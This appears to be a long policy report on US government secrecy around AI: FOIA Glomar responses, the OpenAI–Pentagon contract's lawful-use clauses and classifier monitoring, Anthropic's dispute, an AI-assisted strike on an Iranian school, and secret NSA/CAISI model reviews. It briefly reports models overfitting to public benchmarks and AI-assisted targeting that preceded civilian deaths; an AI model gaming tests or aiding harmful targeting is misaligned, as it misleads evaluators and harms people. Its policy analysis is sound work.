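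### How often agencies use it

Agencies don't have to report how many Glomar responses they give. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *We FOIA'd every federal agency for their 'Glomar' responses* (2024) is the first systematic count. Nearly 300 agencies or parts of agencies supplied data for fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Just over a third had given at least one Glomar response, for a total of more than 5,000, or about 1,000 a year. That is well under 1% of all requests. However, the count leaves out the CIA, the FBI and the State Department, so the true total is higher, possibly much higher.

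The NSA alone gave more than 2,700 of these responses, just over half of the total. The Air Force's investigators followed with 608 and the US Marshals Service with 282, but the Department of Veterans Affairs also gave 202. The NSA always cited the exemptions for classified information and for information that other statutes protect. Other agencies' responses were mostly about people, with 79% citing the law enforcement exemption and 66% the one for personal privacy (many cited both). If someone requests the criminal investigation file of a named person who isn't publicly known to be a suspect, even confirming that the file exists would damage that person's reputation.

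The response has spread beyond the federal government. Wagner found no published state court opinion before 2013 that cited either of the two leading federal cases. Courts in New York, New Jersey and Illinois then considered four cases in which local law enforcement had refused to confirm or deny that records existed, and Indiana wrote a version of the response into its public records law. In all four cases the requester wanted information that would have helped the public oversee the police. Local police forces also use AI, for instance to recognise faces, and they attract fewer specialist lawyers and journalists than the CIA does.

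### Requests about AI

At least one agency has given a Glomar response to a request about AI. In *NSA for Records on the Use of AI Learning in Data Analysis*, Lassiter asked the NSA for records on how it used AI to analyse data and gather intelligence, including algorithms, training data, contracts and any policies on ethical use. In a letter dated 20 March 2023, the NSA treated the existence or non-existence of such records as classified, and it later rejected an appeal. Lassiter complained to OGIS, but the published correspondence mentions no lawsuit, so it seems no judge reviewed the response. The Reporters Committee did not sort its count by subject, so it gives no figure for AI.

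Lassiter might have had a fair chance in court. In a records request, the ACLU (2024) cited an article on AI and cybersecurity that the NSA put on its website in July 2021, and noted that NSA officials had publicly described using AI tools to detect threats to critical infrastructure. After the drone case, a judge might have found it hard to believe that the agency had no records about its use of AI. The NSA could have answered that its statements concerned cybersecurity and that Lassiter had asked about intelligence gathering. But it is hard to see what an enemy would learn from hearing that the NSA has an ethics policy for AI, and outsiders would probably want to know if it lacks one.

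Requests about an agency's dealings with a named technology company face a harder precedent. After a cyberattack on Google in 2010, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the NSA for its communications with Google. The trial court's opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* quotes the agency as acknowledging "a broad range of commercial partners", but the agency would not say whether Google was one. In May 2012, as EPIC records, the D.C. Circuit upheld the NSA's refusal to confirm or deny that it had such records, under a statute that protects information about the agency's organisation and functions. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) notes that widespread news reports of a partnership didn't amount to an acknowledgement by the agency. According to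 JURIST's *Federal appeals court rejects NSA, Google disclosure request* (2012), the court was also concerned that companies would stop working with the NSA if their contacts with it became public. An AI developer that supplies the agency today could make the same argument.

Two 2026 disputes over military secrecy involve no Glomar response. On 15 September the Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026) announced a suit on behalf of The War Horse, a non-profit news organisation. On 31 July, The War Horse had requested records of how the defense secretary and other senior officials used generative AI, partly to find out whether they were entering classified information into commercial systems. The suit alleges that the department missed the legal deadline for producing the records. A Glomar response would be difficult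 to defend, since the fund says that senior officials have talked publicly about using such tools every day. But a delay can keep records from the public as effectively as a Glomar response for as long as it lasts.

The other is a proposal to Congress. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon wanted the defense secretary to have authority to withhold "controlled unclassified information", which the government considers sensitive but has not classified. This would add a ground for ordinary refusals, in which the department could admit that it had a record but withhold the contents. It could still matter a lot for AI, because contracts, test reports and instructions for use are often sensitive without being classified. Transparency advocates told CBS News that the change could significantly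 reduce public scrutiny of the department.

### The government's defence and its critics

The best argument for Glomar responses is that minor facts can reveal secrets when combined. In *Wolf*, the D.C. Circuit compared a piece of intelligence information to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, which may look trivial until someone fits it to others. If agencies always said truthfully whether they had the records requested, a foreign intelligence service could file many requests and soon learn what American intelligence watches and what it misses.

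The government also distinguishes official confirmation from common knowledge. A foreign state may choose to ignore a rumour about an American operation but feel forced to react to an admission. Press reports can be wrong, and in *Connell* the D.C. Circuit reasoned that confirmation by the agency itself removes "any lingering doubts". This explains why leaks don't count as official confirmation. The reasoning is less convincing when the source is a Senate report that the agency helped to prepare for publication, because such a report would leave few readers in much doubt.

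The ACLU of D.C. argues that the response tempts agencies to abuse it, because it defeats a request without the agency having to show why the contents of particular records are exempt. It also says the CIA is using the response more often. The Reporters Committee found a steady rate of use across the agencies that answered, but the CIA wasn't among them, so the committee's figures can't confirm or refute that claim. Wagner's main objection is that the response cuts short the appeals process, because a requester who doesn't know what records exist can hardly argue that an exemption doesn't cover them.

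The case for refusing to confirm or deny is strong when a yes or no would itself tip off a target, as with the ten messaging services, but it is weak for the documents that matter most to a compliance claim, such as a policy, a required assessment or a legal opinion on AI in general, because most people already assume that a large agency has these. OGIS suggests that a requester who gets a Glomar response file a broader request, which may fall into a category that the agency has already acknowledged. Someone checking a claim about AI might therefore ask for the agency's general rules on testing models, without mentioning a particular operation or supplier.

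## Promises of lawful use in military AI contracts the public cannot read

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026 and published several clauses, but neither side has released the full text. Outsiders therefore know that the contract exists, which a Glomar response would neither confirm nor deny, but they can read only the small part that OpenAI chose to publish.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract that lets the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use the company's models on classified networks. It lists three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI says the contract, existing law and its own technical controls together protect these lines.

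### What the published clauses forbid

The central clause allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The wording that follows restricts the military beyond the law only if it rules out some lawful use. Otherwise it restates the law, although it may still give OpenAI a contractual right to object if the military breaks the law.

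Under the clause on weapons, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in January 2023. The contract cites it as requiring rigorous testing of autonomous systems before deployment. The directive also calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that apparently no statute regulates autonomous weapons specifically, only Pentagon policy. OpenAI's red line therefore rules out more than the clause does. If Pentagon policy allowed a weapon to choose its own targets, the published wording would not prevent an OpenAI model from directing it.

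The clause on intelligence promises that any handling of private information will comply with a list of authorities, including the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work. The clause also bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". Existing law leaves a large gap. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told Fortune (2026) that the government may lawfully buy information about Americans from data brokers, and that using AI to analyse it in bulk could amount to mass surveillance.

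After a public backlash, OpenAI published two additions to its Pentagon deal on 2 March. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon states its understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* reported that the earlier wording would have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers "up for grabs". It also reported that the parties had not yet formally signed the new language.

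The words about purchased data are the clearest addition to existing law. Suppose an analyst buys phone location records and asks the model to list everyone who attended a protest in Chicago. The February wording might have allowed this, but the March wording appears to forbid it. If the analyst instead searches the same records for contacts of a suspected foreign agent, and the model returns the names of 40 Americans, it is much less clear that this is "deliberate" tracking of them.

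Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, warns that the word "intentionally" could nullify the prohibition, because compliance may depend on how the military describes a task. Officials have relied on such words before. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that in March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "Not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

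| Published wording | Does it rule out any lawful use? |
|---|---|
| Use for "all lawful purposes" | No |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | No |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, consistent with the listed authorities | Probably not |
| No domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits | No |
| No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data (March) | Yes, but how much depends on "intentionally" and "surveillance" |
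| No use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement (March) | Yes, if it is in the contract |

The last row is conditional because OpenAI reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" this limit but quoted no clause. Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that the provision probably isn't in the contract, since it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. He also doubted that the Pentagon would count it as "surveillance" to build dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases. The March wording weakens this second objection because it explicitly mentions commercial data, but it doesn't mention records the government already holds. Carson and The Intercept both have an interest in the dispute. Carson co-founded Public First, a political group that OpenAI's rival Anthropic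 partly funds, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.

### Who decides what is lawful

A supplier and the Pentagon may disagree about what the law allows. An X user asked Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, whether the contract would let the Pentagon gather or analyse commercially available data at scale. Mulligan replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 government report that described the Defense Department and others collecting such data.

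OpenAI says the Pentagon made clear that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. Tech Policy Press drew the opposite conclusion from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It reasoned that if the Pentagon rejected a ban on mass surveillance because it wanted to allow every lawful use, it presumably thought some mass surveillance was lawful. Both accounts could be true if they rest on different definitions of "mass surveillance", and OpenAI has not published its definition.

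Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the contract lets the Pentagon interpret its limits because it ties them to existing law. Axios reports that the Pentagon defends this arrangement by saying it should handle national security under the law, without a private company dictating terms. That is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not OpenAI's management. The arrangement also makes a promise of lawful use only as strict as the Pentagon's lawyers make it, and outsiders rarely see their advice.

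OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its limits. If so, this could become a real restriction, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. But the published clauses offer little support for the claim. They give a date for Directive 3000.09 only when citing its testing requirement, and the words about human control refer to "Department policy" without a date. The reference to the "FISA Act of 1978" is also inconclusive, because people normally cite a law by its original year and Congress has amended this one many times. An unpublished clause may tie the contract to the current rules more clearly.

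OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms, but it doesn't expect this to happen. Tillipman points out that termination comes only after the misuse. The military's AI deals often seem to be "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement outside the usual federal rules for contract disputes, so a company has only the remedies it negotiated. Termination may also not work in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using its model Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

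If OpenAI ended the contract over a breach, outsiders would learn a good deal, because the company would be giving up valuable business. They learn much less if it stays, because a supplier would stay if it had checked and found no breach, if it could not check, or if it had found a breach but preferred to keep the customer.

Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify its position only by releasing the contract. Rozenshtein, who later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, thought OpenAI might know its red lines were empty, or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but then told a questioner, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, thought the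 March changes fixed the wording but argued that people's safety shouldn't depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

### What OpenAI can check, and who sees the result

OpenAI says its technical arrangements let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Those arrangements may make its checks independent of the Pentagon, but OpenAI is still checking compliance with a contract it wants to keep.

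OpenAI argues that its models can't be used for fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board, because they run only in the cloud and not on "edge devices" such as drones. People with access to the classified network can confirm where the models run, but the public can't. The argument also addresses only part of the concern about weapons, because a model in the cloud can still propose targets. According to the Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, Claude was doing this during the war with Iran.

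OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers into categories so that the company can flag or block some of them. Its cleared staff presumably see the results, and the Pentagon may too. In its announcement, OpenAI does not promise to publish any results, even the number of requests blocked. Classifiers also process only the text, so a request to match two lists of phone numbers could look the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans.

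The remaining safeguard is OpenAI staff with security clearances, both engineers who work alongside the military and safety researchers "in the loop". They are the most likely to understand what a request is for, but they cannot tell the public about classified work. They could take a concern to their employer or to an official watchdog, such as Congress's auditors, who have reviewed Pentagon AI projects. The staff's authority is also limited. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

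Tillipman thinks the technical controls may be the most meaningful protection OpenAI offers, because they can stop a misuse before it happens. But the published clauses don't specify whether OpenAI or the Defense Department would prevail if the controls blocked a lawful use. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards. In a January 2026 memo, however, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and to include "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts within 180 days.

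### What a lawsuit brought out

By September 2026 a FOIA lawsuit had produced some of the missing paperwork. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the military's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The deals began in July 2025 as prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each. All four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of future models.

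A document dated 27 February 2026 on OpenAI's move onto classified networks confirms that the company's engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the military commands that run operations. Its "System Oversight" section might show how OpenAI checks the military's use of its models, but the government blacked out all of it. The papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

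The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a version of the contract labelled "P00003" required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

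The Intercept asked the government whether the clause was in the final agreement. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that answer. A Pentagon official suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full account and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow at some point.

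OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft, and that OpenAI had rejected it and "never agreed" to it. The Pentagon issued a narrower denial, saying that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would be true if the clause was only ever in a draft, but also if both sides signed it on 6 February and replaced it three weeks later.

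Outsiders can be fairly confident that the Pentagon wanted the wording, because both the document and OpenAI's account say so. They cannot tell whether OpenAI signed it. Evans's denial deserves more weight than a general assurance of compliance, because it is specific and the lawsuit could still produce a document that contradicts it. The signed paper of 6 February and the lawyer's initial confirmation are evidence against the denial, though the lawyer may simply have trusted the department's files.

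Readers also can't tell from the phrase "minimal refusal" how the models behave. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks it probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals of legitimate requests, since ordinary chatbots turn down much routine military work. The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading about "Mission Models" that might settle the question, but the government redacted all of its text. As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported the release of the "correct" version.

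### When the supplier doesn't know

The other companies' position shows how little a supplier may be able to check. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most of the dead were children. The military used Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir, to help choose targets. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

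The Intercept recounts that when Bloomberg later asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the strike had involved the company's tools, he did not know. His answer leaves open whether Claude played a part. But if he couldn't say months later, Anthropic would have had little basis for assuring anyone that the military had kept to the company's terms in that strike. One likely reason he didn't know, which Tillipman describes, is that when a model reaches the military inside another company's product, separate agreements may govern its use, and the developer may have little control. OpenAI's cloud arrangement and cleared staff could let it see more of how the military uses its models, although its executives might then be unable to discuss what they knew.

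Palantir denies responsibility, saying there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). That is a weaker claim than saying that evidence clears the software, and outsiders cannot test either claim without the Pentagon's records. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that a human probably made the final decision. If he is right, the military may have bombed a school while meeting a requirement for human control.

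The Pentagon has investigated the Iran school strike but has not published its findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says that the inquiry began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July. Officials have since told reporters that outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026).

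### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to accept similar terms. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted the company to replace its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons with wording that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic argued that current law had not anticipated AI. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reports that the company asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, and the Pentagon refused. Anthropic would not sign, and Hegseth designated it a "supply-chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Other suppliers now know they could be punished for insisting on their own limits, so their acceptance of the Pentagon's terms is weaker evidence that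 the terms are safe.

The courts have split over the designation. In August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court probably would.

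## Government tests of AI models with secret criteria and results

The Pentagon is a customer of AI developers, but another part of the US government tests their models before release. A developer can then tell customers or legislators that the government has reviewed its model. During 2026 it became much harder for outsiders to learn what such a review involves and what its results are.

### The federal testing centre

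The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order by President Biden, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and the Trump administration renamed it. By late October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months in the job.

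CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements provide for evaluations before release and other research. Some testing takes place in classified settings. Developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards, which lets testers see how much a model could help someone who got past its refusals, for example to attack a computer.

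### Evaluations completed and evaluations published

News reports sometimes confuse the tests CAISI has completed with those it has published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credits it with "a public track record of more than forty evaluations". CAISI had completed roughly that many but published far fewer. An unpublished evaluation may still make a model safer if the developer fixes the problems testers find, but outsiders can't check the tasks or the score, and may not know the test took place.

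Several of CAISI's published reports concern Chinese models. One from September 2025 described security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and another, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, appeared on 1 May 2026. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that determine how they behave, so CAISI needed no confidentiality agreement to test them.

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, relying on unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put a new executive order into effect (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter of 26 June to two White House officials (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA in testing but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research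 "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The Associated Press overstated the case when it wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST lists items on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, open-weight models that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June and 14 August, after the reported instruction. On 24 November the centre also published draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until 22 February. The guidance covers how to test for uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone with a task such as making a weapon, but it does not replace the results for a particular model.

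The halt therefore seems to apply mainly to American models, or perhaps to any model whose weights are private. It is hard to tell which, because nobody has published the instruction. There is an innocent explanation, since American developers share their models in confidence and Z.ai gives its models away. But readers of the government's reports will mostly see the faults of Chinese models, whatever faults American models have. The selection experiments by Farina and colleagues suggest that many readers won't adjust enough for the missing results.

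### What the executive order sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gives several agencies 60 days to create two things. The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments lead the work, with the NSA acting for Defense. They need only consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

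The agencies must first develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, such as skill at breaking into computers. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Literally, this phrase refers to setting the threshold, but PBS and others take it to mean that the NSA also decides which models qualify. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

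Section 3(b) then calls for a voluntary framework with three parts. Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality and security. And they can work with the government to choose those partners. Early access could let a bank or an electricity company find and fix its own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as the period before public release, but the public may have to wait longer, and the order sets no limit on that wait.

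The order has no pass mark and does not specify what should happen if officials find a danger. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could go through the whole process without a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons or whether it obeys instructions. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

Critics doubt that participation is voluntary. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in its title. One reason for doubt is a directive that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June, which gives developers a strong reason to volunteer. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the group's lawsuit over the framework, says the directive led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos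 5 within 90 minutes. The department relied on an export-control power that, the group says, the government had never used to control access to a model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after restoring Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners whose names remain secret.

### What is classified and what is merely withheld

The benchmarking process is classified because the order requires it, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. The order does not require the framework to be classified. When the White House confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government could have published the framework but chose to keep it among the officials and companies involved.

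By October the government had changed at least its argument. According to Bot Mutiny, it cited the FOIA exemption for national security among its reasons for withholding the framework, and warned in its letter of "grave damage" if the records came out. The two statements may be compatible if the document includes a classified passage about the threshold, or if someone classified it after August. But a classified passage would not normally justify withholding the unclassified pages around it, and the government says it can't release any part of the document.

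The government says the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Outsiders don't know how many of CAISI's unpublished results on American models are classified, how many contain trade secrets, and how many NIST could post on its website immediately.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose an American company has nearly finished Heron, a fictional model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The company plans to sell access to it and keep the weights private. The framework is secret, so the details below come from the order's text and from what participants told reporters.

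| Step | What the developer learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| The company asks whether Heron is covered | The terms of the framework, and eventually an answer | Nothing |
| Officials run the classified benchmark | As much of the assessment as they see fit to share | Nothing |
| Officials have access to Heron for up to 30 days | The conditions of access, and any findings they pass on | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
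| The company and the government choose trusted partners | The partners' names | Nothing |
| The company releases Heron to everyone | How customers use it | What Heron does, and whatever the company says about the review |

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives more detail on the third step. The government would keep Heron in a high-security environment for the 30 days, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and no single office would run the review, so it may be hard to say afterwards who concluded what. The White House reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release. That is sensible, but if the company retrained Heron on day 20, the officials' findings might not apply to the released version.

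If Heron scored below the threshold, it would leave the process at the second step, and the public could not tell it apart from a model that had never entered. Axios reports that the framework applies only to closed models, so it would not cover Heron if the company planned to publish the model's weights. This gap is large, because any attacker could use an open model with the same skills as soon as its developer posted it. Many companies with less advanced models also expect to fall outside the framework. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry, like the public, does not know which models are included or where the thresholds lie.

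### What "the government has reviewed this model" can mean

Heron's maker could then truthfully announce that the government had reviewed the model. The announcement would be equally true if the NSA had only said that Heron was too weak to count, if a few officials had tried it for an afternoon, or if CAISI had tested an earlier version under its separate agreement. It would also be true if a month of hard testing had exposed serious problems, whether or not the company then fixed them, which the order does not require.

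None of these amounts to government approval. PBS reports that when Trump signed the order, the White House said on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". A developer that implies official endorsement is claiming more than the government does.

The bare statement is close to neutral, in Milgrom's sense, as evidence of safety. Safe and dangerous models can both go through a review that has no pass mark, and the maker of either kind would be happy to mention it. A more specific statement might count against the model. If its maker says that the government used the full 30 days, the model was presumably covered, so it must have scored highly on a test of how well it can attack computers. Buyers might welcome that skill, but it makes the model more dangerous if misused.

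The review could still have benefits that outsiders can't see. A month's warning might let the government protect its own networks, or let a trusted partner repair a flaw that Heron would otherwise have exposed. But these benefits depend on what officials do with their access, which outsiders can't learn from a statement that officials had it.

### The case for secrecy

A published cyber benchmark could help attackers. Its tasks would show what the NSA's experts consider worth attacking, and some might rely on flaws that software makers haven't fixed. Detailed scores would show criminals which model to use for each kind of break-in. If the threshold were public, a developer could train its model to score just below it and avoid the review.

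Secret questions also make a test better. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. In effect, they learn the answers and score well without having the skill. Scale therefore withholds the data for its own chemistry benchmark. Confidentiality probably also makes developers more cooperative, since a company may hesitate to lend its best unreleased model to officials who might publish the model's weaknesses.

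These are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, but much weaker reasons to keep the framework secret, which sets out who may ask for a review, who gets access and under what conditions. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and argued that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. Fortune could not establish whether the administration was protecting national security or avoiding comments from outsiders.

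The critics have different concerns. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told PBS that the order was "a step in the right direction" and liked that it was voluntary, but worried that it was vague about how the NSA would select models. In October, Conner noted in Lawfare that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question particularly affects Britain, because its AI Security Institute has worked with CAISI. Hendrix (2026), in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix*, supports Protect Democracy's lawsuit as the editor of Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication that reports on AI governance. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that cuts to agencies and outside influence undermine trust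 in the administration's ability to oversee AI at all.

The objections come from an unusually wide political range. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the government to share "the parameters of the process" for reviewing models. Its signatories include Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets. Semafor counted more than two dozen organisations behind the letter. People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI can agree on this request because they all need to know what the present rules are.

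### Which details could be released safely

To decide whether to withhold a detail, the government can ask whether an attacker would act differently after learning it. An attacker would learn something from a list of benchmark tasks, but probably couldn't use the rule on how long a review lasts, or the fact that reviewers tested version 2.1 of a model in August. The government could publish the framework's text without the threshold and say which subjects its tests cover. It could also let developers confirm which version it tested and when.

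Scale's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, shows that results can be public while questions stay secret. Scale built it with CAISSI to measure how models handle chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. It wrote 600 questions and tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models generally got about half right, and the best got about two-thirds. They also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Publishing these results alerts readers to a worrying risk without giving them dangerous information. Scale has a commercial interest in showing that this approach works, because it sells evaluations and would like the government to commission more. Still, officials could do the same for many cyber tests by reporting overall scores and leaving out the individual tasks.

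The easiest first step might be for the government to report each year how many models developers submitted, how many were covered, and how often officials asked for a change and got one. US intelligence agencies already publish annual figures on some of their surveillance orders without naming the targets. Outsiders could not use counts of model reviews to draw certain conclusions about any one model, but they could better judge how strict the process is. If officials reviewed 20 models in a year and never asked for a change, their review would look like the lax audit in the earlier numerical example, unless the models had no faults.

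Only a handful of companies make closed frontier models, so a report that there was one covered model in July might reveal which model it was to anyone who follows the industry. Publishing annual totals a few months late would reduce this risk. Identification would often do little harm anyway, since companies tend to advertise how capable their best models are.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group's account of the case, lists two White House offices and the departments of Commerce and the Treasury as defendants. The group asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of participants, and the legal basis for the arrangement, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It requested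 the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate repairs to software flaws.

The group's main argument for speed was that developers release new models every few weeks or months. If litigation took years, it said, officials would have applied the rules to many models before the public learned what they were. The group therefore submitted a draft order requiring the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and produce the records by the end of the month (Protect Democracy, 2026).

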